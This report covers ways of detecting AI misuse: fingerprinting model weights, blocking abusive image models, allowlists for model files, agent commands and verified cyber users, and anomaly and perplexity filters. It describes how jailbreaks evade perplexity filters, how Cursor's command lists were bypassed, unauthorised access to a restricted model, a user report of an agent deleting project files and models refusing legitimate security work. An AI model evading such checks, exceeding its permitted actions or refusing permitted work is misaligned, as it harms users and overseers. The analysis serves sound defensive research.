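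An absent mark proves much less, because the text may be human, too short, heavily edited or from a generator with no mark or a different one. How much it lowers the chance that a text was generated depends on the detection rate. Suppose a fifth of a class's essays came from a generator that uses SynthID-Text, and false positives are rare enough to ignore. At Liang and colleagues' detection rate for unchanged text, an essay without a detected mark has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of having come from that generator. If the students paraphrased the generated essays first, the chance is about 11%. If they used a generator without that watermark, the chance that an essay was generated is still 20%, the same as before the test.

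## Recognising known model weights

A watermark shows where an output came from, but only if whoever runs the generator adds one. Someone with access to the generator can try to recognise the model itself. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, often billions of them, and anyone with the file containing them can run the model.

A list of image hashes can't keep up with a model that continually generates new abuse images. The IWF points out that offenders can train such models on photographs of real abuse, which victimises the children in them again. A hosting site that recognises the model can remove it and block further copies. Developers also have commercial reasons to identify models, since a rival may have stolen one or released it under a different name and licence. A customer may want to check that a server is running the model they are paying for, not a cheaper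 one.

### Hashing the weight file

The simplest method compares the weight file's cryptographic hash with those of known models, so it finds only exact copies. It needs no threshold, and false positives are very rare as long as the list entry is correct.

People often change model weights for ordinary reasons. They convert the weights to another file format, or *quantise* them, which means storing each number less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. They *fine-tune* a model by training it further on a small set of examples, or *merge* two models by combining their weights. Each of these changes produces a file with a different hash, even if the model behaves almost exactly as before, so the lack of a match doesn't show that a model is new.

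### Fingerprints from weights and internal activity

A *model fingerprint* is a feature of a model's weights or behaviour used to recognise that model or its descendants. A basic version treats the weights as one long vector and measures cosine similarity, as some prompt filters do with embeddings. Suppose the original weights form a vector *w*, and fine-tuning adds a change *δ* that is at right angles to *w* and 1% of its length. Then

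cos(*w*, *w* + *δ*) = |*w*|² / ( |*w*| × √(|*w*|² + |*δ*|²) ) = 1/√(1 + 0.01²) ≈ 0.99995

Even a change of 10% leaves the similarity at 0.995. Models trained separately from different random starting points should score far lower, because unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. This leaves a wide gap in which to set a threshold.

A direct comparison can still fail because the same network's weights can be listed in more than one order. For example, a tiny network might have two internal units whose results it adds together. The first unit multiplies the input by 2 and then by 3, and the second multiplies it by 5 and then by 1. The network's weights are (2, 5, 3, 1), and it multiplies any input by 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11. Swapping the units changes the weights to (5, 2, 1, 3). The network still multiplies by 11, but the cosine similarity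 between the two lists is only 0.67.

HuRef, a weight-based method, compares combinations of weights that stay the same after such reordering, like the 11 in this example. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that HuRef converts these combinations into a picture so that people can see the resemblance between related models. HuRef also uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a developer prove a fingerprint is genuine without revealing the weights.

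*REEF* (2024) describes a method that compares what happens inside two models when they read the same texts. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which reran it, used 200 texts and recorded each model's activity at one layer, at the last token of each text. For each model, this gives a table of 200 rows and 200 columns that shows how similar its responses to every pair of texts are. The score is

CKA(*K*, *L*) = ⟨*K*c, *L*c⟩ / ( ‖*K*c‖ × ‖*L*c‖ )

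where *K*c and *L*c are the two tables after centring, which removes their averages. This is the cosine similarity of the tables, treated as two long vectors. A score of 1 means that the two models agree about which texts are alike. The tables are the same size even if one model has more internal units than the other, so REEF can compare models whose weights don't line up.

### Fingerprints from behaviour

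Instructional Fingerprinting can help identify a model on another company's server when the investigator can only send it questions. Before releasing a model, the developer trains it to give an unusual reply to a secret question. If a suspect model gives the same reply, it is probably a copy or descendant of the original, since an unrelated model would almost never give that reply by chance.

A dishonest developer could look for an odd reply that a rival's model already gives and claim to have planted it. The Chain & Hash method makes such claims harder by using a cryptographic hash to choose the replies. *ImF* (2025) describes it as strongly resistant to deliberate erasure, but criticises planted pairs in which the reply has little to do with the question, because they stand out from the model's normal behaviour.

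LLMmap sends a model a few chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models, so the developer doesn't have to plant anything. This suits a customer who wants to know what a server is running, but it can only recognise models whose replies somebody has already collected. Fine-tuning or hidden instructions from the server's operator may also change how a model answers.

The methods require different kinds of access.

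| Method | What the person checking needs |
|---|---|
| File hash | The weight file and the known model's hash |
| HuRef | The weights of the suspect model, and the weights or stored fingerprint of the known one |
| REEF | The ability to run both models and read their internal activity |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | The ability to send questions, and a secret planted before release |
| LLMmap | The ability to send questions, and earlier replies from known models |

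A hosting site has the weights, so it could use any of these methods in principle. But planted fingerprints won't help it much against abusive models, because their makers have no reason to plant them. The developer of the original model could plant one that later versions inherit, but it would show only that a version came from that model, not whether the version is abusive.

### How well fingerprints identify related models

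*Beyond QA Matching* tested REEF on 34 models and found that its scores separated related models from unrelated ones well but not perfectly. REEF's AUC was 0.968 in one comparison and 0.951 in another, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Any threshold would miss some related models or wrongly match some unrelated ones.

The study also used REEF to rank the possible sources of a suspect model in 22 cases. The true source came first in 15 cases and in the top three in 21. Such a ranking would help an investigator decide which models to examine more closely, but it is poor evidence for an accusation. The top-ranked model was wrong in 7 of the 22 cases, and a ranking puts some model first even when the true source isn't among the candidates.

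A threshold would avoid that last problem but would be hard to choose. In the same study, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and the version that Alibaba fine-tuned to follow instructions scored only 0.816. A threshold of 0.9 would miss this pair, while a lower one could let in more false matches.

Weight-based fingerprints have done better in at least one comparison. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) tested an adapted version of HuRef and a new weight-based method on 29 pairs of models, and both perfectly separated related pairs from unrelated ones.

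A perfect score on 29 pairs is much weaker evidence than a hosting site would need. Even if all 29 pairs had been unrelated, finding no false matches would be compatible with a false-match rate of up to about 10%. At a rate of just 1%, a site that compared each upload with 250 known abusive models would wrongly match about 92% of harmless uploads, assuming the errors were independent. The study leaves the risk of false matches in large collections for further research.

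Researchers usually test planted fingerprints by changing the model and counting how many of the secret questions still get the planted reply. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints survived quantisation. Most of its models also kept them after fine-tuning on either of two public datasets, one of general instructions and one of medical conversations. *EverTracer* (2025), which compared several methods, recorded some cases where the fingerprint could no longer be verified at all after fine-tuning.

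The results also depend on the type of change. *CTCC* (2025) fine-tuned models on three datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples, merged them with other models, and tried *pruning*, which removed 10% or 20% of a model's weights. ProFlingo, one of the methods it tested, worked fairly well after fine-tuning and merging but badly after pruning.

Merging models can weaken a planted fingerprint. *FPEdit* (2025) describes merging a fingerprinted copy of LLaMA2-7B with the chat version, which had no fingerprint. Fewer planted replies generally survived as the chat version's share rose, but a fingerprinting method called UTF kept all of its replies at every ratio. UTF relies on tokens that models rarely see in training, so the chat version probably had little effect on how the merged model responded to them.

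Most of these results come from researchers comparing their own method with its rivals. *EverTracer* and *CTCC* each report that their method holds up especially well against merging. An independent test of all the methods on the same models would be more convincing.

These studies provide less evidence about deliberate adversaries than their use of the word "attack" suggests. *CTCC* calls its fine-tuning adversarial, but it used public instruction datasets that an ordinary developer might use. An adversary who understood a particular fingerprint could choose changes aimed at it, which would be a harder test. The study that gave HuRef a perfect score did not establish how well weight-based fingerprints would withstand adversarial fine-tuning or merging.

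The evaluations also used language models, whereas the abusive models that hosting sites most need to recognise generate images. The error rates for image models may differ.

### Blocking abusive models on hosting sites

At least two companies have said publicly that they use lists of hashes to block known abusive models. Their accounts appear in Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* (2025), which covers the year to April 2025.

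Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models, maintains its own list. Users who report a model must provide evidence that it produced the prohibited content. Once Civitai verifies the problem, it removes the model, adds its hash to the list and automatically blocks later uploads of "this same model". That wording suggests exact matching, though Thorn doesn't specify the type of hash. Civitai also checks daily for copies elsewhere on the site.

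Civitai said it had removed 258 models optimised for producing CSAM and stopped 380 attempts to upload such models. If the matching is exact, the blocked uploads show that people often share these files without changing them, as they do with abusive photographs. That is a good reason to keep a hash list even though matches are easy to break. But a few persistent users could account for many of the attempts, and the figure excludes any altered copies that Civitai did not recognise.

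A model has to be found before it can go on a known-bad list. At the time, Civitai did not test new models for the ability to produce CSAM before hosting them, and it acknowledged that this could delay detection. Civitai's figures are self-reported, and *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025), an earlier report in the series, states that Thorn did not audit the data companies gave it.

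Invoke, which makes image-generation software, used a list from Thorn of models verified as optimised for producing CSAM. In 2024, NIST still described this kind of shared database as needing development. Invoke reported no attempts to upload a listed model to its hosted service. Offenders may have avoided a service that monitors prompts, or used models that weren't on the list.

Invoke also put the check into its open-source program, which people run on their own computers. Invoke receives no data from those computers, so it can't tell whether the check has ever blocked anything.

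There is no public evidence that any computing provider checks the models its customers run against a list of known abusive ones. Google told Thorn that its cloud terms forbid using the service for child sexual exploitation, but did not describe any check on customers' weights. Such a check would require a provider to inspect its customers' private files, which many customers would resist.

There is no public evidence that any hosting site blocks abusive models with fingerprints like HuRef or REEF. One likely obstacle is that these fingerprints are designed to recognise a model's ancestry, not what somebody later trained it to do. In November 2024, for example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most popular base model among offenders on dark-web forums devoted to child sexual abuse, but people have also built many harmless models on it.

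Suppose one person fine-tunes the original model into an abusive model and another fine-tunes it to draw landscapes. Each change is 1% as long as the original weight vector and at right angles to both that vector and the other change. The cosine similarity between the two new models is 1/(1 + 0.01²), or about 0.9999. A similarity threshold loose enough to catch modified copies of the abusive model would probably catch the landscape model too.

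A matcher could subtract the original weights and compare only the changes. In this example the two changes have a similarity of 0, so the landscape model would no longer match. But further training of the abusive model would also lower its similarity much more. If somebody added a second change, equal in length to the first and at right angles to it, the similarity between the first change and the sum of both would fall from 1 to 0.71. With the original weights included, the similarity would still be above 0.9999.

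A site could instead block the whole Stable Diffusion 1.5 family, since the original can itself produce CSAM. This would remove many models that people use legitimately. Civitai was trying the less drastic approach of modifying these models so that they could no longer produce such images.

### UK law on models made to produce CSAM

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", which means a thing made or adapted for creating, or helping to create, child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition can cover a weight file as well as a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

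The offence applies throughout the UK. It covers models that produce indecent photographs or images that look like photographs and, outside Scotland, models that produce certain other prohibited images of children. The official copy of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* from 25 August 2026 still marked the offence as not in force.

The definition presumably excludes a general-purpose model that can produce CSAM but that nobody made or adapted to do so. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is probably an example. A court would therefore need to know whether somebody had made or adapted a model to produce CSAM, and a fingerprint showing that the model descends from Stable Diffusion would not establish that.

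A hosting service does not commit the offence by storing a user's file if it did not know the file was a CSA image-generator and removes it promptly once it knows. The service would normally know this once the file matched a verified hash. However, this part of the Act doesn't require hosts to search for such files, so a host that never checks could still be protected.

Anyone who builds a fingerprint list has to hold the abusive models at least briefly, which would ordinarily count as possession. The Act provides a defence for people who can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. An organisation that deletes a model and keeps only its file hash can't compute a fingerprint later. People who maintain image lists have the same problem when they switch to a new hash function.

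Someone may also have to test a model to confirm that it is abusive. The British government has moved to allow authorised testing, which could give list maintainers a firmer basis for adding a model than the examples that users send in.

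## Allowlists: permitting only what is known to be good

A hosting site that blocks known abusive models still accepts any abusive model that nobody has reported. An *allowlist* instead names what a service permits, and the service blocks everything else. This stops unknown harmful items along with unknown harmless ones.

An allowlist blocks more harmless items when more of them are new. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 uploaded images, 50 abusive pictures got through because nobody had listed them. An allowlist of approved pictures would have stopped all 50, but also nearly all of the 9,850 harmless ones, since most people upload photographs that no reviewer has seen. An allowlist works much better on an office computer that runs the same thirty programs every day.

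### Approved programs

*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by NIST, explains how an organisation can run only approved software ("whitelist" is an older word for allowlist). According to the guide, an organisation can get a list from a supplier or make its own by scanning a newly installed computer that nobody has used. Any malware already on that computer goes on the list too.

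Each allowlist entry must identify a program. A filename is weak, because an attacker can give a malicious file the same name. A publisher's digital signature is stronger, and a list based on signatures rarely needs changing. But such a list permits everything the publisher has signed, including old versions with known security flaws.

A cryptographic hash matches exactly one file, which is a weakness on a blocklist but a strength on an allowlist, because the computer won't run an altered copy. A security update also alters the file, so someone has to add the new hash before the update will run and remove the old one to block the flawed version.

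Many products reduce this work with *trusted updaters*, programs whose changes go onto the list automatically. But anyone who takes control of a trusted updater can add any program to the list. Most products also have an audit mode, which records unlisted programs without blocking them, so an organisation can see which programs the list would block before enforcing it. Sedgewick and colleagues still expect an organisation to need dedicated staff. They strongly recommend allowlisting for high-risk computers, but consider it generally impractical for homes and small offices, where nobody manages the computers centrally.

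An allowlist also controls only which programs start, and an attacker may be able to misuse an approved one. Most products check files in storage and don't detect tampering with a program in memory. Some can't distinguish between individual scripts, so an organisation that needs one script has to permit every script of that type.

### Model files that can run code

Loading an AI model can be as risky as running a program. Many developers save models in *pickle*, a format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and those instructions can call almost any Python function, including ones that run commands on the computer. On Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, researchers have found pickle files that steal passwords.

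A *scanner* looks for functions or operations that are on a list of dangerous ones. A *restricted loader* calls only functions that are on a list of safe ones. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two tools of each type on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones.

| Tool | What it lists | Malicious models missed | Harmless models wrongly flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
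| ModelScan | Dangerous functions | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Dangerous operations during loading | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Safe functions, one list for all models | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Safe functions, a separate list for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

Five of the nine models that ModelScan missed used dangerous functions that weren't on its list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that no such list can be complete, because it would have to cover nearly every Python library. Scanners can also have faults themselves, and JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three critical flaws in the widely used PickleScan.

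The weights-only loader blocked 95 harmless models, all from 4 of the 16 software libraries in the test. PickleBall analyses each library's source code, typically in 14 seconds, to work out which functions its models need. It loaded 46 of those 95 models, but blocked 2 that the weights-only loader had accepted. Most of its remaining errors occurred because model files used inconsistent names for permitted functions.

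The 37.7% figure probably overstates the rate in ordinary use, since those four libraries supplied more than a third of the harmless models. Kellas and colleagues also examined 1,426 popular collections that offered only pickle files. In 15.4% of them, at least one model needed a function that the weights-only loader doesn't permit.

Blocking harmless files can also lead people to switch the protection off. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, disabled the weights-only loader in their code because it could not open their models. This left users with only scanners and their own judgement. Hugging Face's scanner marked parts of one popular flair model as suspicious, although the model was harmless.

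Trail of Bits, a security company, reports a much better balance for the allowlist in its tool Fickling. The company collected 3,000 pickle files from the most popular collections on Hugging Face and found that most used the same few functions. It reviewed these functions by hand and permitted only the harmless ones. In its test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones.

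The gap between Fickling's 1% rate of wrongful blocks and PickleBall's 20% may come largely from the choice of files. Trail of Bits built Fickling's list from popular files and tested it on files from the same site, without saying whether the two sets overlapped. Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on a set that included many models from libraries that need unusual functions.

The perfect detection rates also call for some caution, because the malicious files in the PickleBall study called functions that no sensible allowlist would contain. A restricted loader was therefore almost certain to stop them. A harder test would use attacks built entirely from permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on these loaders but could not rule one out.

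Fickling also has general safety checks that use a blocklist. In February 2026, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23875 · Pypi · Fickling* (2026) recorded that these checks had rated some dangerous files as probably safe. The developers responded by adding the missing entries to the blocklist. *SafePickle* (2026) proposes a trained classifier instead, partly because existing scanners often flag harmless models.

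### File formats that hold no code

A safer solution is a format that can't contain instructions. SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only a model's weights, so there are no functions for a scanner to check. GGUF, a 2023 format designed for fast loading, has no known dangerous operations either. A company that accepts only these two formats has a two-entry allowlist that needs very little upkeep. Trail of Bits advises developers to avoid pickle if they can.

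In March 2025, 44.9% of the popular collections on Hugging Face still contained pickle files, and 21% offered no other format. The pickle-only collections had more than 400 million downloads a month. Developers who switch to SafeTensors often keep the old pickle file beside the new one, and people who fine-tune a model may add another.

A safe file format protects only the computer that loads the model. Someone can save a model built to generate abusive images as a SafeTensors file, and it will load without running hidden code.

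### Permitted commands for coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that writes software and can run commands on the user's computer. Cursor, a code editor with such an agent, let users turn off the approval step and list commands that the agent must not run. This had the same weakness as a list of dangerous functions, because different commands can have the same effect. In 2025, after researchers had shown that the list was easy to get around, Information Security Buzz reported that Cursor would retire it in the next release and advised users to switch to a list of permitted commands. Users later noted in *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, that the list had disappeared from the settings.

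Cursor's allowlist had a fault too. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, describes an error in the software that checked the list, which let unlisted commands run without approval. A correct check would have prevented this, and Cursor fixed the error in version 1.3.

Misuse of commands that really are on the list is harder to prevent. According to danusminimus's *The Agent Security Paradox When Trusted Commands In Cursor Become Attack Vectors*, a researcher reported such a case to Cursor in August 2025, and the company released a fix the following January. Cursor describes the allowlist as "best-effort" in its guidance. A list of permitted websites has a similar weakness, since a trusted site may carry material that strangers have posted.

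An approval can also go out of date. Check Point Research found in 2025 that once a user had approved an external tool, Cursor kept trusting it even if someone later changed what it did. Cursor could detect such a change by storing a cryptographic hash of the approved version, but it would then have to ask the user again after every legitimate update.

Cursor can now run the agent's commands in a sandbox. One user complained in *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous* that the command list no longer blocked anything in this mode, and that the strict version had become a legacy setting. Another said that the agent had deleted project files while in the sandbox. These are individual complaints, but they point to a difference between a sandbox and an allowlist. A sandbox can protect the rest of the computer from a harmful command, but the agent can still damage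 the project's files because it needs to change them to do its work.

### Approved users

AI companies also use allowlists to decide who may use a model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

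Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got around the restriction on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. Listing an organisation also brings in its employees and suppliers, so far more people might leak access than there are entries on the list.

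Anthropic has since replaced the single list with tiers. Its *Cyber Verification Program* offers Defense Access for work such as analysing malware, Red Team Access for authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences, and Specialized Access for testing systems such as power grids. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Each organisation can have up to 75 users with Red Team Access and 25 with Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

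Approval mainly changes which safeguards apply. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos model and Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, are the same underlying model. Approved users still can't use Mythos for extortion or mass destruction of data, and they remain subject to Anthropic's safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many security workers had been finding that AI models refused their legitimate requests. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue reduces refusals for defensive work on some models, while Red adds specialised models for advanced testing. For the newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, only Red reduces refusals.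 OpenAI says individuals can't apply for Red.

### Who is left out

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 organisations would join the first 50 or so. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then, organisations had been lobbying for access for two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI has since said that its own programme includes thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations.

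The evidence that companies request favours established applicants. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with security certificates and show recent work. A skilled newcomer may meet none of these requirements. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers an applicant's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria can exclude people for reasons unrelated to their own conduct, though they are reasonable ways to judge risk.

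Checks can also go wrong. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing OpenAI's identity check and then being told that the check had failed or the account was ineligible. Anthropic had approved the same person at once. OpenAI's support staff reportedly said they could not pass the case on. This is one person's account, and the researcher may not know the full reason for the rejection, but it shows why an allowlist of users needs an appeal process. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days.

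Governments can also change an allowlist. The US government suspended all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

### When an approved account is misused

An identity check establishes who an applicant is, but not what they will do or whether someone will steal their account. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

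Both companies try to make accounts harder to steal. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins even in its lowest tier, and will stop accepting long-lived access keys. It also normally keeps records of what approved users do, so staff can review suspicious activity.

OpenAI's terms for organisations put much of the legal risk on the customer, who is responsible for everything anyone does with approved credentials. The customer must report suspected misuse immediately and cover claims from third parties if someone breaks the programme's terms. OpenAI can also end access without a refund. These terms give a legitimate company strong reasons to supervise its staff, but they will hardly deter a thief using that company's account. Withdrawing access also can't undo an attack or fix a software flaw that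 the thief has already found with the model's help.

### Why nobody can list acceptable questions

An allowlist works well when the harmless items are few and recur often. In Kellas and colleagues' sample, 219 collections contained models that the weights-only loader would refuse, but those models used only 36 unlisted functions. A reviewer could check all 36 and, if they were safe, add them to the allowlist, which would make all 219 collections usable. File formats are even fewer. Users are more numerous, but a company can check each one once and then let them make thousands of requests.

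An allowlist of exact questions would refuse almost everybody, because questions seldom repeat in the same words and there are too many possible wordings to review. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, sequences of ten words. If only one in a billion billion were a sensible question, there would still be a trillion to review. A bank's chatbot could offer forty prepared questions and nothing else, but customers could then not ask questions in their own words.

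Listing permitted topics makes the list shorter, but a fallible classifier then has to decide whether each new question belongs to one of them. Whether to allow a request may also depend on who makes it. A request to test a company's defences is acceptable from a tester the company has hired but not from a burglar, even if both use the same words. Verified access solves part of this problem by checking the person instead of the question. Anthropic still warns approved users that its classifiers may block some of their permitted work.

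## Anomaly detection: flagging what is unusual

*Anomaly detection* flags activity that differs from the norm, without using a list of known bad items. A company can measure its ordinary traffic, even though nobody can list every acceptable question. An anomaly detector usually just marks unfamiliar activity for investigation, whereas an allowlist blocks it.

The software first builds a model of normal activity. It then scores each new event by how far it departs from that model, and passes the high scores to an investigator. Suppose an account sends 40 requests on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10. One simple score is

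*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *x* is today's count, *μ* is the average and *σ* is the standard deviation. If the account sends 95 requests today, its score is 5.5, and a threshold of 4 would flag it. Somebody may have stolen the password, or the owner may be a student with an essay due tomorrow.

Unlike a trained prompt classifier, an anomaly detector needs no labelled examples of harm. It learns only from normal activity, so it can notice a kind of misuse that nobody has seen before. But its score measures how unusual something is, so harmful activity that happens every day may look normal.

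### Axelsson's argument about false alarms

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson calculated how rare false alarms must be for a system that detects computer intrusions to be useful. The example was a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions.

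If a detector catches 70% of intrusions and wrongly flags one in 100,000 other events, 58% of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and at most two alarms a day, or about 2%, are real. Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention at that rate. Studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested that they lose faith in an alarm even when half its warnings are real.

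Axelsson found only one study with usable error rates for anomaly detection, and its false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high. The best signature-based detectors came close to the target, but the detection rates of such systems fell sharply on new attacks. This evidence was thin even at the time. Axelsson also acknowledged that an intruder using a stolen identity may leave traces in many events, which gives an anomaly detector more chances to catch the intruder than the example allows.

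When malicious requests are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alerts, and a busy AI service can have a great many to check. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 90 of those and flags 1% of the harmless requests, which is 99,999. Investigators then have 90 true alerts among about 100,000. If those are one day's requests and each alert takes a minute to check, the company needs about 210 people working eight-hour days.

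| Harmless requests flagged | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

Catching all 100 malicious requests would add only ten true alerts, so the company gains much more by reducing false alarms.

A provider also doesn't have to act on every alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond to alarms, because acting on all of them is too expensive and ignoring them makes the detector useless. Another option is to run a second automatic check on the alerts. If it kept 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, investigators would receive about 1,080 alerts, 81 of them true. That number is manageable, but the calculation assumes that the two checks make independent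 mistakes. In practice, both may well flag the same strange but innocent request.

### Why the method disappointed in network security

By 2010, researchers had published a great deal on anomaly detection for computer networks, but few organisations used it. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010).

Anomaly detection is difficult partly because normal network traffic varies enormously. Even on one network, the amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs can change greatly within a short time. A detector therefore has to either tolerate large deviations, and so may miss an attack, or raise alarms constantly.

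An intrusion detector's mistakes also do more harm than an online shop's bad book recommendation, which the customer can ignore. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack may seriously damage the organisation. Machine learning had succeeded mostly in tasks where errors did less harm, or where the software had plenty of examples of everything it needed to recognise.

Sommer and Paxson's other main concern was what they called the semantic gap, the difference between finding something unusual and knowing what it means. A large file transfer at 3 a.m. may be a theft or a new backup system. The detector can flag the transfer as abnormal, but someone who knows the organisation has to work out whether it is harmful.

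They did not rule out anomaly detection, but advised researchers to choose a narrow task and understand exactly which attacks they wanted to find. That advice is hard to follow for a general chatbot, whose users may ask about subjects as different as tax law, poetry and computer viruses.

### Perplexity filters

In 2023, researchers applied anomaly detection to prompts by measuring how improbable their wording was. *Perplexity* is a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, use the standard formula

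PPL(*x*) = exp[ −(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁) ]

where *t* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. If a four-token text has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had faced four equally likely choices at every step. If the last token had a probability of only 1/2,048, the perplexity would be 16.

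Perplexity filters were a response to automated jailbreaks that add apparent gibberish to a harmful request. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. Almost 90% of these attacks scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Short phrases often scored high, especially when they contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

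*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a small example, also using GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of about 137, and "This film is bad" about 237. Changing "good" to "goodd" raises the perplexity to 1,045. Alon and Kamfonas found that the best threshold for a filter based on perplexity alone was about 1,000, so such a filter would block this harmless sentence because of one typo.

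Adding prompt length as a second measure reduced the problem, since the attacks were long and many of the odd harmless prompts were short. A classifier trained on both measures caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks, though it learned from labelled attacks and so was no longer purely an anomaly detector. It caught none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people, because these read like normal prose.

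Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) got similar results in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* with filters based on five other models. The filters stopped about 99% or more of the machine-made attacks. They also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions when scoring the whole prompt, and 9% when scoring it in short sections. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to refuse one harmless request in ten, but thought the filter could help identify prompts that deserved further checks.

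Attackers with white-box knowledge almost always got past the filter that scored whole prompts, but only about 20% of their attacks got past the one that scored short sections. Making the attacks less conspicuous also made them less effective against the model.

Jain and colleagues set their perplexity filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among the plainly worded harmful requests in their test set, so all of those requests passed by design. A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because a clear, grammatical request for help with a crime is quite probable as English. A perplexity filter strict enough to catch such requests would also refuse a large share of ordinary writing.

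Google later found much the same. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text and poorly against one that produced readable text. It also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics may cause false positives. The check can require almost no extra computation, since a model already calculates the necessary probabilities as it runs.

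Perplexity may be better suited to computer logs, which are more repetitive than conversation. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) describes a language model trained on normal security logs, which scores how unexpected each new entry is given the earlier ones and flags any entry that scores above a threshold. This method relies on attacks changing the vocabulary or order of the entries, so an intruder who only does what employees normally do would be harder to find.

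### Patterns across requests and accounts

Some misuse shows up only when someone looks at many requests together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, discuss one such case, in which people used language models to apply for jobs under false identities. Each request, such as one for a cover letter, could have come from any job seeker.

The basic idea comes from research on image classifiers. Some attackers send a classifier many slightly different pictures to learn how it responds, so a defender can look for runs of similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that innocent users also send similar pictures, such as a series of stills from a security camera. It adds that defences which examine one account at a time can fail if the attacker has several.

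For language models, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a detector that keeps each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30, and has a model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC (where 1 means perfect separation) rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. With a version of Llama Guard trained for the task, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

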